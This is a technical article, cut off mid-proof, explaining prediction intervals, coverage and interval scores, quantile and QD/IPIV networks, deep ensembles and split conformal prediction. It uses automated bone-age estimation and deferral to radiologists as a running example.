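# Interval-output networks, deep ensembles and conformal prediction as uncertainty estimates for regression, and their use in deferring to a human

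## Prediction intervals, how they are judged, and the decision to defer

A regression model predicts a number from data about a case. One medical use is estimating bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, which doctors compare with the child's actual age when they treat growth disorders. A radiologist finds bone age by comparing a radiograph of the hand with an atlas of reference images, and software can do the same. More than 200 radiology departments use one commercial program, BoneXpert, according to *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include the program's maker.

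Suppose a model estimates a girl's bone age from a radiograph as 120 months. From that number alone, her doctor can't tell whether a radiologist might have said 118 or 150. If the model also reports a range, say 106 to 134 months, the doctor can see how far off the estimate may be. The hospital can also have the software withhold its answer (abstention) and pass the case to a radiologist (deferral) when the range is too wide.

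Methods that produce such ranges belong to a field called uncertainty quantification. When someone's safety depends on the model, the ranges most need to contain the true value as often as stated and to show which cases a person should handle.

### An interval for one child and an interval for an average

A prediction interval is a pair of bounds, L(x) and U(x), computed for one input x. It should contain the true value y with a stated probability, the nominal level:

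Pr[L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x)] ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the permitted miss rate. At a nominal level of 90%, α is 0.1.

People easily mistake a confidence interval for a prediction interval. A confidence interval gives a range for an average, and it can be far narrower. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a reference page from the US standards institute, has a formula that makes the gap visible. Given n past observations with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the prediction interval for the mean of m new ones is

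x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/m)

where t comes from a standard table. Say that the model has answered "120 months" for 100 past radiographs, and that the radiologists' readings of those images average 120 with a standard deviation of 8.5 months. For one new child, m is 1, t is 1.66 and the 90% prediction interval runs from 106 to 134. Drop the 1/m term and the formula gives the 90% confidence interval for the average reading of all such images, which runs from 118.6 to 121.4. With 10,000 past radiographs the confidence interval would shrink to a fraction of a month, while the prediction interval would stay at about 14 months either side, because children and readings would vary as much as before. The formula assumes that the readings follow a bell curve. A large sample makes that assumption fairly harmless for an average, but it does nothing of the kind for a single new case.

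A confidence interval has a fixed target, and only its bounds vary from sample to sample, whereas both the bounds and the outcome vary for a prediction interval. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) points out that scoring a confidence interval like a prediction interval mixes up the fixed and random quantities.

Zhang, Heck and colleagues report in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes. In the experiments in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it, compared with people who saw 95% prediction intervals. Showing "118.6 to 121.4" beside one girl's estimate would encourage the same mistake.

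### Coverage, calibration and the worst-off group

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, call intervals perfectly calibrated when coverage equals the nominal level, so 90% intervals that contain 99% of true values are miscalibrated because they are too cautious. In research on abstention, "coverage" instead means the share of inputs that the model answers. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, call that share the acceptance rate, which avoids confusing the two meanings.

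Coverage measured on a test set is an estimate of a method's long-run coverage. The usual test set for bone-age models, from a 2017 challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), has 200 radiographs. On samples of that size, a method with 90% long-run coverage will typically score between 86% and 94%.

Intervals that perform well on average can also fail for one group of patients. In Martin and colleagues' study of 1,103 radiographs of healthy children in Los Angeles, BoneXpert's typical error (root mean square) was 0.55 years overall but 0.75 years for African American girls. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an interval of ±0.9 years would cover roughly 90% of children whose errors match the overall figure, but roughly 77% of the African American girls.

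Worst-group coverage, the lowest coverage in any of a set of predefined groups, reveals such a failure. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) treats it as a practical substitute for the stronger goal of correct coverage at every input, which no method can guarantee from a finite sample. The measure works only if someone has chosen the right groups beforehand.

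### Why coverage needs a second number

High coverage is easy to achieve with wide intervals. A program that returned "between 0 and 228 months" for every radiograph would be right about every child up to the age of 19, but the interval would be too wide to be useful. Lawal and colleagues give the extreme case of a method that always returns the whole number line and so has 100% coverage.

Researchers therefore report width, the upper bound minus the lower, alongside coverage. At equal coverage the narrower interval is normally better, but *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pair of measures can also be gamed. In its example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice, a doctor, tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob, another doctor, tells a random three quarters of his patients "zero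 to five years" and the rest "zero years". Both reach 60% coverage, since three quarters of 80% is 60%. Bob's average width is 3.75 years and Alice's is 4, so Bob scores better, even though he has told a quarter of his patients that they will recover immediately.

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, is the interval's width plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. At a nominal level of 90%, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. The interval [106, 134] is 28 months wide, so it scores 28 if the girl's true bone age falls inside it. If her true bone age is 140 months, which is 6 months above the upper bound, the score is 28 + 20 × 6 = 148.

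With a multiplier of 20, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true 5% and 95% points. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Raising the upper bound slightly adds the extra width to every case's score, but subtracts 20 times as much in penalty for each case above the bound. These changes cancel out when one case in twenty lies above the bound, which is the 5% that a central 90% interval should leave on that side. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound.

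The table below applies the score to four possible intervals for children whose estimate is 120 months, assuming the true values follow a bell curve centered on 120 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

| Interval (months) | Width | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 to 125 | 10 | 44% | 68 |
| 106 to 134 | 28 | 90% | 35 |
| 100 to 140 | 40 | 98% | 41 |
| 60 to 180 | 120 | almost 100% | 120 |

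Bob's trick also fails under the interval score. At a 60% level the multiplier is 5, so a patient who hears "zero years" and recovers after three adds 15 to Bob's total. His average score is worse than Alice's for any spread of recovery times that fits the two percentages. Coverage still has to be checked separately. In one of Lawal and colleagues' tests, the tree-based method NGBoost had the best average rank on the interval score because its intervals were narrow enough to make up for its misses, but it covered only 81% of cases at a nominal 95%.

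### Noise in the outcome and gaps in the model's knowledge

Even a perfect model would need some of the 28 months of width. Martin and colleagues define the true bone age as the average rating of very many experts, which nobody has for a real child. They cite a study in which 12 raters of the same image differed with a standard deviation of 0.58 years, or 7 months. A model that predicted the experts' average perfectly would still need an interval of about 11 months on either side to cover 90% of single readings. This remaining width reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome that more training data would not remove.

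Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. According to *Age Assessment of Youth and Young Adults Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, only 0.1% of the RSNA challenge data came from people aged 18 and 19. That is roughly a dozen radiographs in a database of about 12,000, so a model has very few examples to learn from at those ages, even if radiologists might agree closely about the images.

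Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of model and the features it receives. In bone age prediction, for example, girls mature earlier than boys, so a model that isn't given the child's sex would treat part of that difference as noise. Adding sex as an input would remove that noise. The choice of outcome also matters. Six raters of the RSNA test images differed with a standard deviation of 0.68 years, but the average of their six ratings is off by only about 0.31 years, so a hospital that checks its model against such averages will see less noise than one that checks against single readings.

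The distinction matters for deferral. On a rare or odd case, a radiologist's reading may well be more accurate than the model's, but when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among radiologists, one more reading may do little to resolve it.

### When new cases differ from old ones

Any coverage figure describes the cases on which someone measured it, and later cases can depart from these in different ways.

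- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change in distribution while the relation between input and outcome stays the same: the clinic starts to see more teenagers, though radiologists would read any given image as before.
- **Conditional shift.** The relation itself changes, possibly with no visible change in the inputs: the radiologists switch to a different atlas, so an identical radiograph now receives a different bone age.
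- **Extrapolation.** The input lies outside the range of the training data: a model whose training set stopped at age 16 receives the hand of a 19-year-old.

In practice, it is seldom clear which of these has happened. When doctors in São Paulo tried a US-trained model on their own patients, its average error was 7.68 months, against 4.38 on the RSNA challenge data. *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation* offers two explanations. The Brazilian children may differ physically from those in the training set, and the challenge data used the combined opinion of six radiologists, while the hospital had only its routine reports. The first could be a shift in the inputs, in their relation to bone age, or in both. The second is a difference in how the reference readings were made, which would exist even if the children were identical.

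The mix of patients can matter in the same way. Schön, Meißner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond chronological age*, compared a commercial tool with radiologists' reports on 1,516 children and found an average gap of 4.1 months for orthopaedic patients and 6.6 months for those with genetic or hormonal disorders. Intervals sized on the orthopaedic patients would probably be too narrow for the others. If the disorder shows in the radiograph, moving from the first group to the second is covariate shift. If it does not, the same image goes with a wider spread of readings in the second group, and checking the images alone would not reveal the change. The tool does not assess children under three, which is a crude guard against extrapolation.

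### Ranking cases and stating the size of the risk

In deferral, an uncertainty estimate can be used to rank cases by risk and, separately, to state accurately how large the risk is. If a department's radiologists have time for one radiograph in ten, the software can send them the tenth with the widest intervals, and only the order matters. But the widths must be correct in months for a rule such as "hand over every child whose interval is wider than 36 months", or for a doctor who wants to know whether the interval reaches past a treatment threshold.

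An uncertainty estimate can rank cases well but have poor coverage, or the reverse. Halving every interval in a well-calibrated 90% set keeps the cases in the same order, but coverage drops to about 59% if the errors are normally distributed. Giving every child the same interval of ±14 months may achieve exactly 90% coverage overall, but the widths then give no reason to hand over one child to a human before another.

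Both failures occur in practice. Lawal and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks on engineering data from conditions outside its training, such as ship speeds above any in the training set. Interval width tracked the size of the error fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets (1 would be a perfect match in order, 0 none), but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time. In the same benchmark, a basic conformal method covered at least 94.7% of cases on every dataset when test and training data were alike, but it gave every case the same width and so could not rank cases by likely error. The ensemble's failure looks easier to repair, because multiplying all its widths by a single number could restore the scale. However, Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a multiplier fitted on data from the training conditions would work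 in new conditions.

Ranking cases by risk also requires a definition of risk. Rubi and Katz tested what interval width predicts on 18 datasets, using a measure that equals 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Width scored 0.72 at identifying large errors in the point estimate, but only 0.38 at identifying intervals that missed the truth. The second score is worse than chance because wider intervals tended to contain the truth. Even if intervals had exactly 90% coverage for every individual child, width could not predict misses, because they would be equally common at every width. A hospital can therefore get some help from width in catching large errors, but it needs a different signal to catch intervals that miss the truth.

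Errors of scale are the more dangerous kind for a doctor who reads the interval directly. Gustafsson and colleagues argue that if a model is sometimes confidently wrong, its uncertainty estimates may make it less suitable for safety-critical use, because they create a false sense of security.

### Three ways to produce the interval

An interval-output network learns to output the lower and upper bounds of the interval directly. A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, each usually predicting a mean and a variance, and its interval widens where the networks disagree. Conformal prediction sets the width of a trained model's intervals using the model's errors on labelled cases kept out of training.

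Conformal prediction needs a model to start from, which can be an interval-output network or a deep ensemble. A hospital could train an ensemble on its radiographs and then conformalize it. The common methods add the same constant to every interval's width or multiply every width by the same factor, which corrects the scale but does not change the order of the cases by width.

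## How interval-output networks and deep ensembles estimate uncertainty

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are on labelled examples. A bone-age network trained with the squared error, the usual loss for regression, gives one estimate for each radiograph. To get an interval as well, a developer can change the loss, give the network extra outputs, or train several networks.

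### Learning the bounds as quantiles

A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so a network with two outputs, one for each quantile, can produce it. Quantile regression trains each output with the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, an output q and a true value y, the loss is

τ · (y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y is below q

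At the 95% level, a guess that is 10 months too low gives a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, while a guess that is 10 months too high gives a loss of only 0.5. Training therefore raises the output until the true value exceeds it in one case in twenty.

The losses balance there for the same reason as in the interval score, because adding the pinball losses of the two bounds and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score. For the interval [106, 134] and a true bone age of 140 months, the lower bound is 34 months too low, for a loss of 0.05 × 34 = 1.7, and the upper bound is 6 months too low, for a loss of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. The sum is 7.4, and 20 times 7.4 is the 148 computed earlier. Since the interval score is proper, a flexible network with enough data should approach the correct quantiles for each kind of radiograph. The method doesn't assume that the readings follow a bell curve.

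Neither output's loss refers to the other bound, so where training cases are scarce the 5% output can be higher than the 95% output, giving an interval such as "125 to 118 months". This is called quantile crossing. The interval contains no values and has a negative width, so a rule that defers the widest intervals would treat the case as one of the model's most certain. Swapping the bounds, or having the network output a lower bound and a positive width, puts the bounds in the right order. But the repaired interval may still be only 7 months wide in a region where the network has seen almost no children.

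A network can also fit its training cases too closely, which makes the band between its quantiles too narrow for new cases. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), explained in the next section, corrects the band using cases kept out of training.

### Training on coverage and width

The pinball loss never counts how many true values fall inside their intervals. LUBE (Lower Upper Bound Estimation), which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2011, put that count into the loss:

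LUBE loss = (mean width / range of the outcomes) × (1 + exp(λ · shortfall))

The shortfall is how far coverage in the training data falls below the nominal level, or zero if coverage is high enough, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. Researchers widely used the method to forecast wind speed and energy demand. However, Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018) point out in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* that the product is zero whenever every interval has zero width, however poor the coverage, and networks in their trials occasionally produced such intervals. LUBE's inventors had also stated that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, couldn't minimise their loss. Later users accepted this and used search methods such as simulated annealing instead.

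Pearce and colleagues replaced the product with a sum. Their quality-driven loss, QD for short, is

QD loss = mean width of the intervals that contain their true value + λ · n/(α(1 − α)) · shortfall²

where n is the number of cases in the batch, the small random portion of the training data behind each update of the weights. The first term leaves out intervals that miss, because making those narrower would not help anyone. The second term comes from a probability argument. If each interval independently contained its true value with probability 1 − α, the number of hits in a batch would follow a binomial distribution, which for batches above about 50 cases is close to a bell curve. The negative log-likelihood of an observed coverage then grows with the square of its distance from the nominal level, multiplied by n/(α(1 − α)). In a batch of 100 at a nominal level of 90%, coverage of 85% adds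 2.8λ to the loss and coverage of 80% adds 11.1λ. Coverage of 90% or more adds nothing.

The formula can't yet train a network. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and a tiny change in a bound almost never turns a miss into a hit. The coverage term therefore contributes no slope, only the width term does, and the intervals shrink without stopping. Pearce and colleagues solved this by replacing each hit or miss with a smooth value,

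S(s · (y − L)) · S(s · (U − y)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function S is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s sets how steep the rise is. They rescaled the outcomes to a standard deviation of 1 and used s = 160. A true value 0.01 inside one bound then counts as 0.83 of a hit, a value 0.01 outside counts as 0.17, and a value 0.05 inside counts as practically 1. Cases close to a bound therefore provide the missing slope, which pushes the bounds outwards when coverage is too low.

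QD checks coverage only over the batch as a whole, a weakness that the pinball loss lacks. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 months for nine children in ten, the easy group, and 20 months for the tenth, perhaps a child with a rare disorder. Correct 90% intervals would be about 16 months wide for the easy group and 66 for the difficult one, for an average of 21.4. If the easy intervals were widened to 18.5 months and the difficult ones cut to 32, coverage would rise to 93.5% in the easy group and drop to 58% in the difficult one. Overall coverage would still be 90%, but the average width of the intervals that contain the true value would fall to 19.3, so QD would give these intervals a better score. In this example the difficult children still have the wider intervals, so a hospital could rank cases by width, but those children's "90%" intervals would miss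 the true value about four times in ten.

### Placing the point estimate inside the interval

A QD network outputs a lower and an upper bound but no point estimate. Its users took the midpoint as the estimate, which is a poor choice when outcomes cluster near one end of the interval. *Prediction Intervals* (2020) describes a successor, QD+, which adds a third output for the point estimate and extra loss terms to train that output. QD+ also uses a slower procedure to merge the intervals of several networks.

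Simhavev, Katz and Rokach (2020) proposed a simpler design in *PIVEN*, which later work calls IPIV. One shared network feeds three outputs, or heads: the bounds L and U, and a value head v that always lies between 0 and 1. The point estimate is

ŷ = v · U + (1 − v) · L

With bounds of 106 and 134 months and v = 0.6, the estimate is 122.8 months. The estimate always lies within the interval, whatever v is. The loss gives equal weight to the squared error of ŷ and to a version of QD in which √n replaces the factor n/(α(1 − α)).

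Simhavev and colleagues had another reason for adding the value head. They argue that a QD network overfits to the cases its intervals capture, because QD's width term leaves out the cases they miss. The squared error includes every case, and because ŷ depends on U and L, every case also affects the bounds.

They compared the full design with versions that lacked parts of it on ten standard tabular datasets. One version fixed v at 0.5, which made the estimate the midpoint of the interval, and another had a point estimate that was not tied to the bounds. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the root mean square error was 1.65 for the full design, 2.27 for the midpoint version and 2.16 for the untied one. The interval widths barely differed, at 0.42, 0.45 and 0.42. The pattern was similar on most of the other datasets, so tying the estimate to the bounds seems to improve the estimate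 much more than the interval.

The tie also affects deferral. Rubi and Katz point out that when an IPIV interval contains the true value, the point error can't be larger than the interval's width. For [106, 134], the largest possible error is 28 months, with the estimate at one end and the true value at the other. Deferring the cases with the widest intervals therefore lowers the errors among the remaining cases almost automatically. When an interval misses the true value, the error can exceed the width. Rubi and Katz also regard width as mainly a signal of aleatoric uncertainty, so their own system, SelPI, adds a separate abstention mechanism to IPIV. When they delayed the coverage penalty at the start of training, the two bounds crossed and never recovered.

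### Predicting a mean and a variance

A mean-variance network, a design from 1994, outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² and treats the true value as a draw from a bell curve with those parameters. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this curve gives to the true value, which apart from a constant is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalizes large errors heavily unless the network also predicts a large variance, and the first term penalizes a large variance whatever the error. Suppose the estimate is 20 months off. The loss is 5.2 with a predicted variance of 64 and falls to 3.5 with a variance of 400. If the estimate is only 2 months off, the same increase in variance raises the loss from 2.1 to 3.0. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. The network can therefore learn the noise level from the size of its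 errors on similar cases, without being given the noise level as a label.

The 90% interval runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ, which is right only if the noise is normally distributed. Pearce and colleagues compared the mean-variance network with QD on two artificial datasets. Its bounds were very close to the ideal ones when the noise was normal, but poor when the noise followed the strongly skewed exponential distribution. QD's bounds were reasonably close on both datasets, except where data were sparse.

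The same loss can also worsen the fit of the mean. When training updates μ, the size of each case's correction is its error divided by its predicted variance. Suppose the network misreads one radiograph by 20 months, with a predicted standard deviation of 20 months, and another by 2 months, with a predicted standard deviation of 2 months. The corrections are 20/400 = 0.05 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the case with ten times the error has a tenth of the influence.

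*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) traces a common failure to this division. If the network fits a region badly early in training, it raises the predicted variance there, which reduces the region's weight in the loss and keeps the fit bad. The predicted variance then reflects the network's failure to learn rather than noise in the data. A hospital that defers cases with wide intervals would still send those children to a radiologist, so the failure isn't dangerous in itself, but the radiologist would be reading images that a better-trained network could have handled.

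The remedy in the same work, β-NLL, multiplies each case's contribution to the gradient by σ^(2β). Setting β = 0 changes nothing, while β = 1 cancels the division by σ², so the mean trains as it would under squared error. The recommended starting value is β = 0.5, which gives both radiographs in the example a pull of 1. Sluijterman (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, argues for a different adjustment, regularising the mean and the variance separately. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a network from fitting noise, and using a single setting for both outputs amounts to assuming that the mean and the variance are equally complicated functions of the input.

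### Combining several networks

None of the single networks described so far separately estimates the uncertainty due to gaps in what it has learned. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny QD network that has learned an upper bound of 0.9 from data at x = 1. At x = 2, where it has no data, it outputs an upper bound of 1.8 because its one weight multiplies the input.

A deep ensemble addresses this by training the network several times and comparing the results. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

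1. Take a mean-variance network and make several copies, five by default, each with its own random starting weights.
2. Train every copy on the whole training set with the Gaussian loss above, shuffling the cases differently for each. They also suggest, as an option, training on slightly altered inputs chosen to raise the loss.
3. For a new input, collect the M means and M variances and combine them into one mean and one variance.

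The combined mean is the average of the members' means, and the combined variance is

σ*² = average of the members' variances + (1/M) · Σ (μ_m − μ*)²

The first part estimates the noise. The second is the member disagreement, the variance of the means across the ensemble.

Suppose five networks predict 118, 121, 120, 125 and 116 months from the girl's radiograph, each with a variance of 64. The average is 120. The deviations are −2, 1, 0, 5 and −4, their squares add up to 46, and the disagreement is 46/5 = 9.2. The total variance is 64 + 9.2 = 73.2, the standard deviation is 8.6, and the 90% interval runs from about 106 to 134 months. For a second child, the networks might predict 100, 112, 120, 131 and 137 months, again each with a variance of 64. The average is still 120, but the disagreement is 175 and the interval runs from about 95 to 145 months. A single network with the same noise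 estimate for both children would give them equally wide intervals.

The interval needs both parts of the formula. For the girl, disagreement alone would give a "90%" interval of 115 to 125 months, and the earlier table showed that such an interval contains the true value only 44% of the time. In engineering, some users train plain networks without a variance output and report only the spread of their predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which uses ten networks to stand in for a simulation of a car's bumper beam, reports a band of two standard deviations across the networks. Simulations may have very little noise, in which case leaving out the variance output matters less than it would in a clinic. Even so, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on similar engineering models, warns against reading the spread as total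 uncertainty or as a calibrated interval.

Developers can build ensembles from other kinds of network too. Pearce and colleagues average the upper bounds of several QD networks and add 1.96 times their standard deviation. For the lower bound, they average the lower bounds and subtract 1.96 times their standard deviation. Simhayev and colleagues do much the same with IPIV.

All members of a deep ensemble are trained on the same data. An older alternative, bagging, trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies of medical image segmentation, in which software outlines organs or lesions. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had instead reused networks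 from cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data.

Kirscher and colleagues compared the two constructions on three datasets. True deep ensembles were better calibrated and slightly better at flagging failed cases. The failure-detection score (lower is better) improved from 9.7 to 9.3, from 4.6 to 4.4 and from 5.7 to 5.5. On two of the datasets, the cross-validation networks better matched where human raters disagreed. Each cross-validation network had trained on only 80% of the cases, so part of the difference may come from the amount of data.

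### What the members' disagreement means

Researchers dispute what the 9.2 in the girl's case represents. The five networks share the same training cases, labels and architecture. Sluijterman attributes the differences between repeated training runs mainly to the random starting weights and the random order of the batches. Disagreement among the networks therefore directly measures how much the prediction for this girl depends on those two random factors.

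The usual argument for treating disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty is that accidents of training should affect a prediction only where the data leave the answer open. The members agree on a radiograph when the training set has thousands like it, because every network has to fit them, but they can learn different functions when there are few. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* makes this argument, and Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard in their survey of the field.

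The argument fails for errors that all the members share. If every label in the training set came from an atlas that reads six months too high for the hospital's patients, all five networks will read six months too high, and they will disagree no more than before. Members can also be too similar. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks for data that consist of linked points, and finds that separately trained members learn very similar functions. In its regression tests, the disagreement was well below the estimated noise variance, whereas an earlier computer vision study had found disagreement about five times the noise variance. The members still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors grew, a problem discussed in a later section.

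Jain and Bates (2025) give the best evidence for ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start from a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is how much more certain a prediction would become if one knew the model's correct parameters. They prove that, with enough data, one can estimate this by retraining the model on many randomly reweighted copies of the training set. They then split the estimate into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed, which controls the starting weights and data shuffling.

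On four classification tasks, including ones with natural images, skin lesions and news articles, the seed part made up roughly 65% to 83% of the total disagreement, and the data part made up the rest. An ordinary deep ensemble, which takes far less computation than the full procedure, produced 83% to 94% as much disagreement and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.96.

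Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the fuller procedure is incomplete. They tested a regression problem using data they generated themselves, so they knew the true function and the noise. The function swings rapidly with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is smooth but noisy on the right. To measure how much a trained network's predictions vary, they drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The predictions of a deep ensemble of 10 networks trained on one dataset varied less than those of these 200 networks, because the ensemble did not capture how predictions would change with different data.

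The more serious failure in their test came from bias. On the left, regularisation led all the members to smooth over the swings in the same way. Because they agreed, the epistemic estimate stayed low. Their errors were large, so the variance outputs rose, indicating noise that did not exist. For bone age, if the real noise variance is 49 and every member is off by 5 months in some group of children, the networks will tend to learn a variance of 49 + 25 = 74. The total interval may then be about the right width for children like those in the training data. But a hospital that deferred on disagreement alone would not send these cases to a radiologist, who could correct the error.

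The two groups agree that an ensemble captures variation from random seeds, but they differ over how much epistemic uncertainty it misses. Jain and Bates assume in their proof that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right, which rules out lasting bias, and they acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful for deep networks. Jiménez and colleagues count bias as epistemic, since a better model would remove it. Their definition is more useful for deferral, because the decision should depend on whether a human would do better, and that doesn't depend on whether the networks disagree. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately, on held-out cases or with expert help.

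Young (2026) takes the objection further in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. If every training case has the input x = 0, where the labels are coin flips, and the label at x = 1 is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, fixed in advance, then collecting more cases at x = 0 leaves the label at x = 1 a fifty-fifty guess. A single observation at x = 1 would settle it. A bone-age dataset that stops at age 16 comes close to this. More radiographs of younger children would do little to reduce uncertainty about a 19-year-old's hand, while a few from 19-year-olds might reduce it a great deal. People who describe epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data could reduce need to specify where the data come from.

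Young then proves that disagreement does not always reflect this uncertainty. When models are trained across many tasks, all members can converge to the same prediction, so disagreement falls to zero while the uncertainty remains. Young's other result concerns a simplified version of an ordinary deep ensemble, in which every member fits one fixed dataset exactly. The variance across members then equals the squared scale of the random starting weights times the squared length of the part of the new input that the training data do not constrain. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the reported variance, even though the data and the child are the same.

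That formula undermines disagreement as a measure of how large the uncertainty is more than as a way to rank inputs by uncertainty. For a fixed starting scale, disagreement still rises as inputs move away from the training data, so it could help identify unfamiliar radiographs even if its value in months means little. It would not identify a familiar-looking radiograph that every member gets wrong.

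One response is to train each member for a different assumed amount of change between the training data and future data, as Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In an ensemble of five with the default setting, one member learns from all the cases in each batch, and the others learn only from the 87.5%, 75%, 62.5% and 50% with the highest losses. These high-loss cases often come from small groups, so the members disagree more where such groups would matter. The method did better than ordinary ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at choosing which cases to answer, but the tests covered only classification.

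### Costs of training and use

An interval-output network needs one training run and computes its interval in a single pass. A deep ensemble multiplies the computation for training and prediction, and the storage, by the number of members. Training and running the members in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. The extra passes of a five-member ensemble are unlikely to matter for a hospital that reads one radiograph at a time. The extra computation matters more in a vehicle that has to react within milliseconds, or when each training run takes weeks.

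| Method | Training runs | Passes per new case | Separate signal for gaps in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball-loss network | 1 | 1 | None |
| QD or IPIV network | 1 | 1 | None |
| Mean-variance network | 1 | 1 | None |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | Disagreement between means |
| QD or IPIV ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | Disagreement between bounds |

Counting only the training runs underestimates the computation QD needs. Pearce and colleagues call its training fragile. Their QD ensemble needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps, and two to ten times as many passes through the training data as an ensemble of mean-variance networks. Getting an epistemic signal from QD therefore requires both longer training and extra ensemble members.

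Some methods approximate a full ensemble with less computation by sharing most of the weights between members or by saving several versions of one network during a single training run. Wang and colleagues report that weight sharing gives estimates comparable to a standard ensemble's with much less computation. In Gillis and Trappenberg's comparison, however, the best uncertainty estimates came most consistently from ensembles whose members were full networks that had converged to different solutions.

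Using fewer members to save money also makes the measured disagreement less reliable. Suppose a very large ensemble would show a disagreement of 10 for the girl's radiograph, and that the members' means follow a bell curve. The disagreement among five members would fall between about 1.4 and 19 nine times in ten. Her interval would hardly change, extending between 13 and 15 months on each side, because the noise variance of 64 makes up most of the total variance. But if a hospital ranked children by disagreement alone, their order would depend partly on chance. Using ten members would narrow the range to about 3.3 to 17, but would take twice the computation.

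## How conformal prediction builds an interval, and what it guarantees without shift

Conformal prediction can be added to an interval-output network or a deep ensemble to guarantee that 90% intervals will contain 90% of true values, which neither method guarantees on its own. It relies on the model's errors on the calibration set, the labelled cases kept out of training. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed the idea in the late 1990s. Most users now choose the split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, because it needs only one trained model.

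### The split procedure

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the following steps for n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α:

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data and keep the other part for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, compute the absolute error |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the model's estimate.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
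4. For a new case, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose a hospital keeps 99 radiographs for calibration and wants 90% intervals. The position is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 16 months, the girl with an estimate of 120 months gets an interval of 104 to 136 months. Every other child's interval also extends 16 months on either side of the estimate.

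The formula has n + 1 rather than n because it counts the new case too. For a 90% interval with 20 calibration cases, it gives the 19th smallest error. Using the 18th, which is 90% of 20, would give an average coverage of only 18/21, or 86%. With eight cases, the formula gives the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. Kato, Tax and Loog (2024), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*, call this a clear limitation for people with small datasets.

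### Why the coverage is at least 90%

The girl's true bone age is unknown when the software reports the interval, but the model's error on her radiograph is already a fixed number. That error and the 99 calibration errors make a set of 100, and we assume that no two are equal. The proof has four steps.

1. The interval contains her true bone age exactly when her error is no larger than q.
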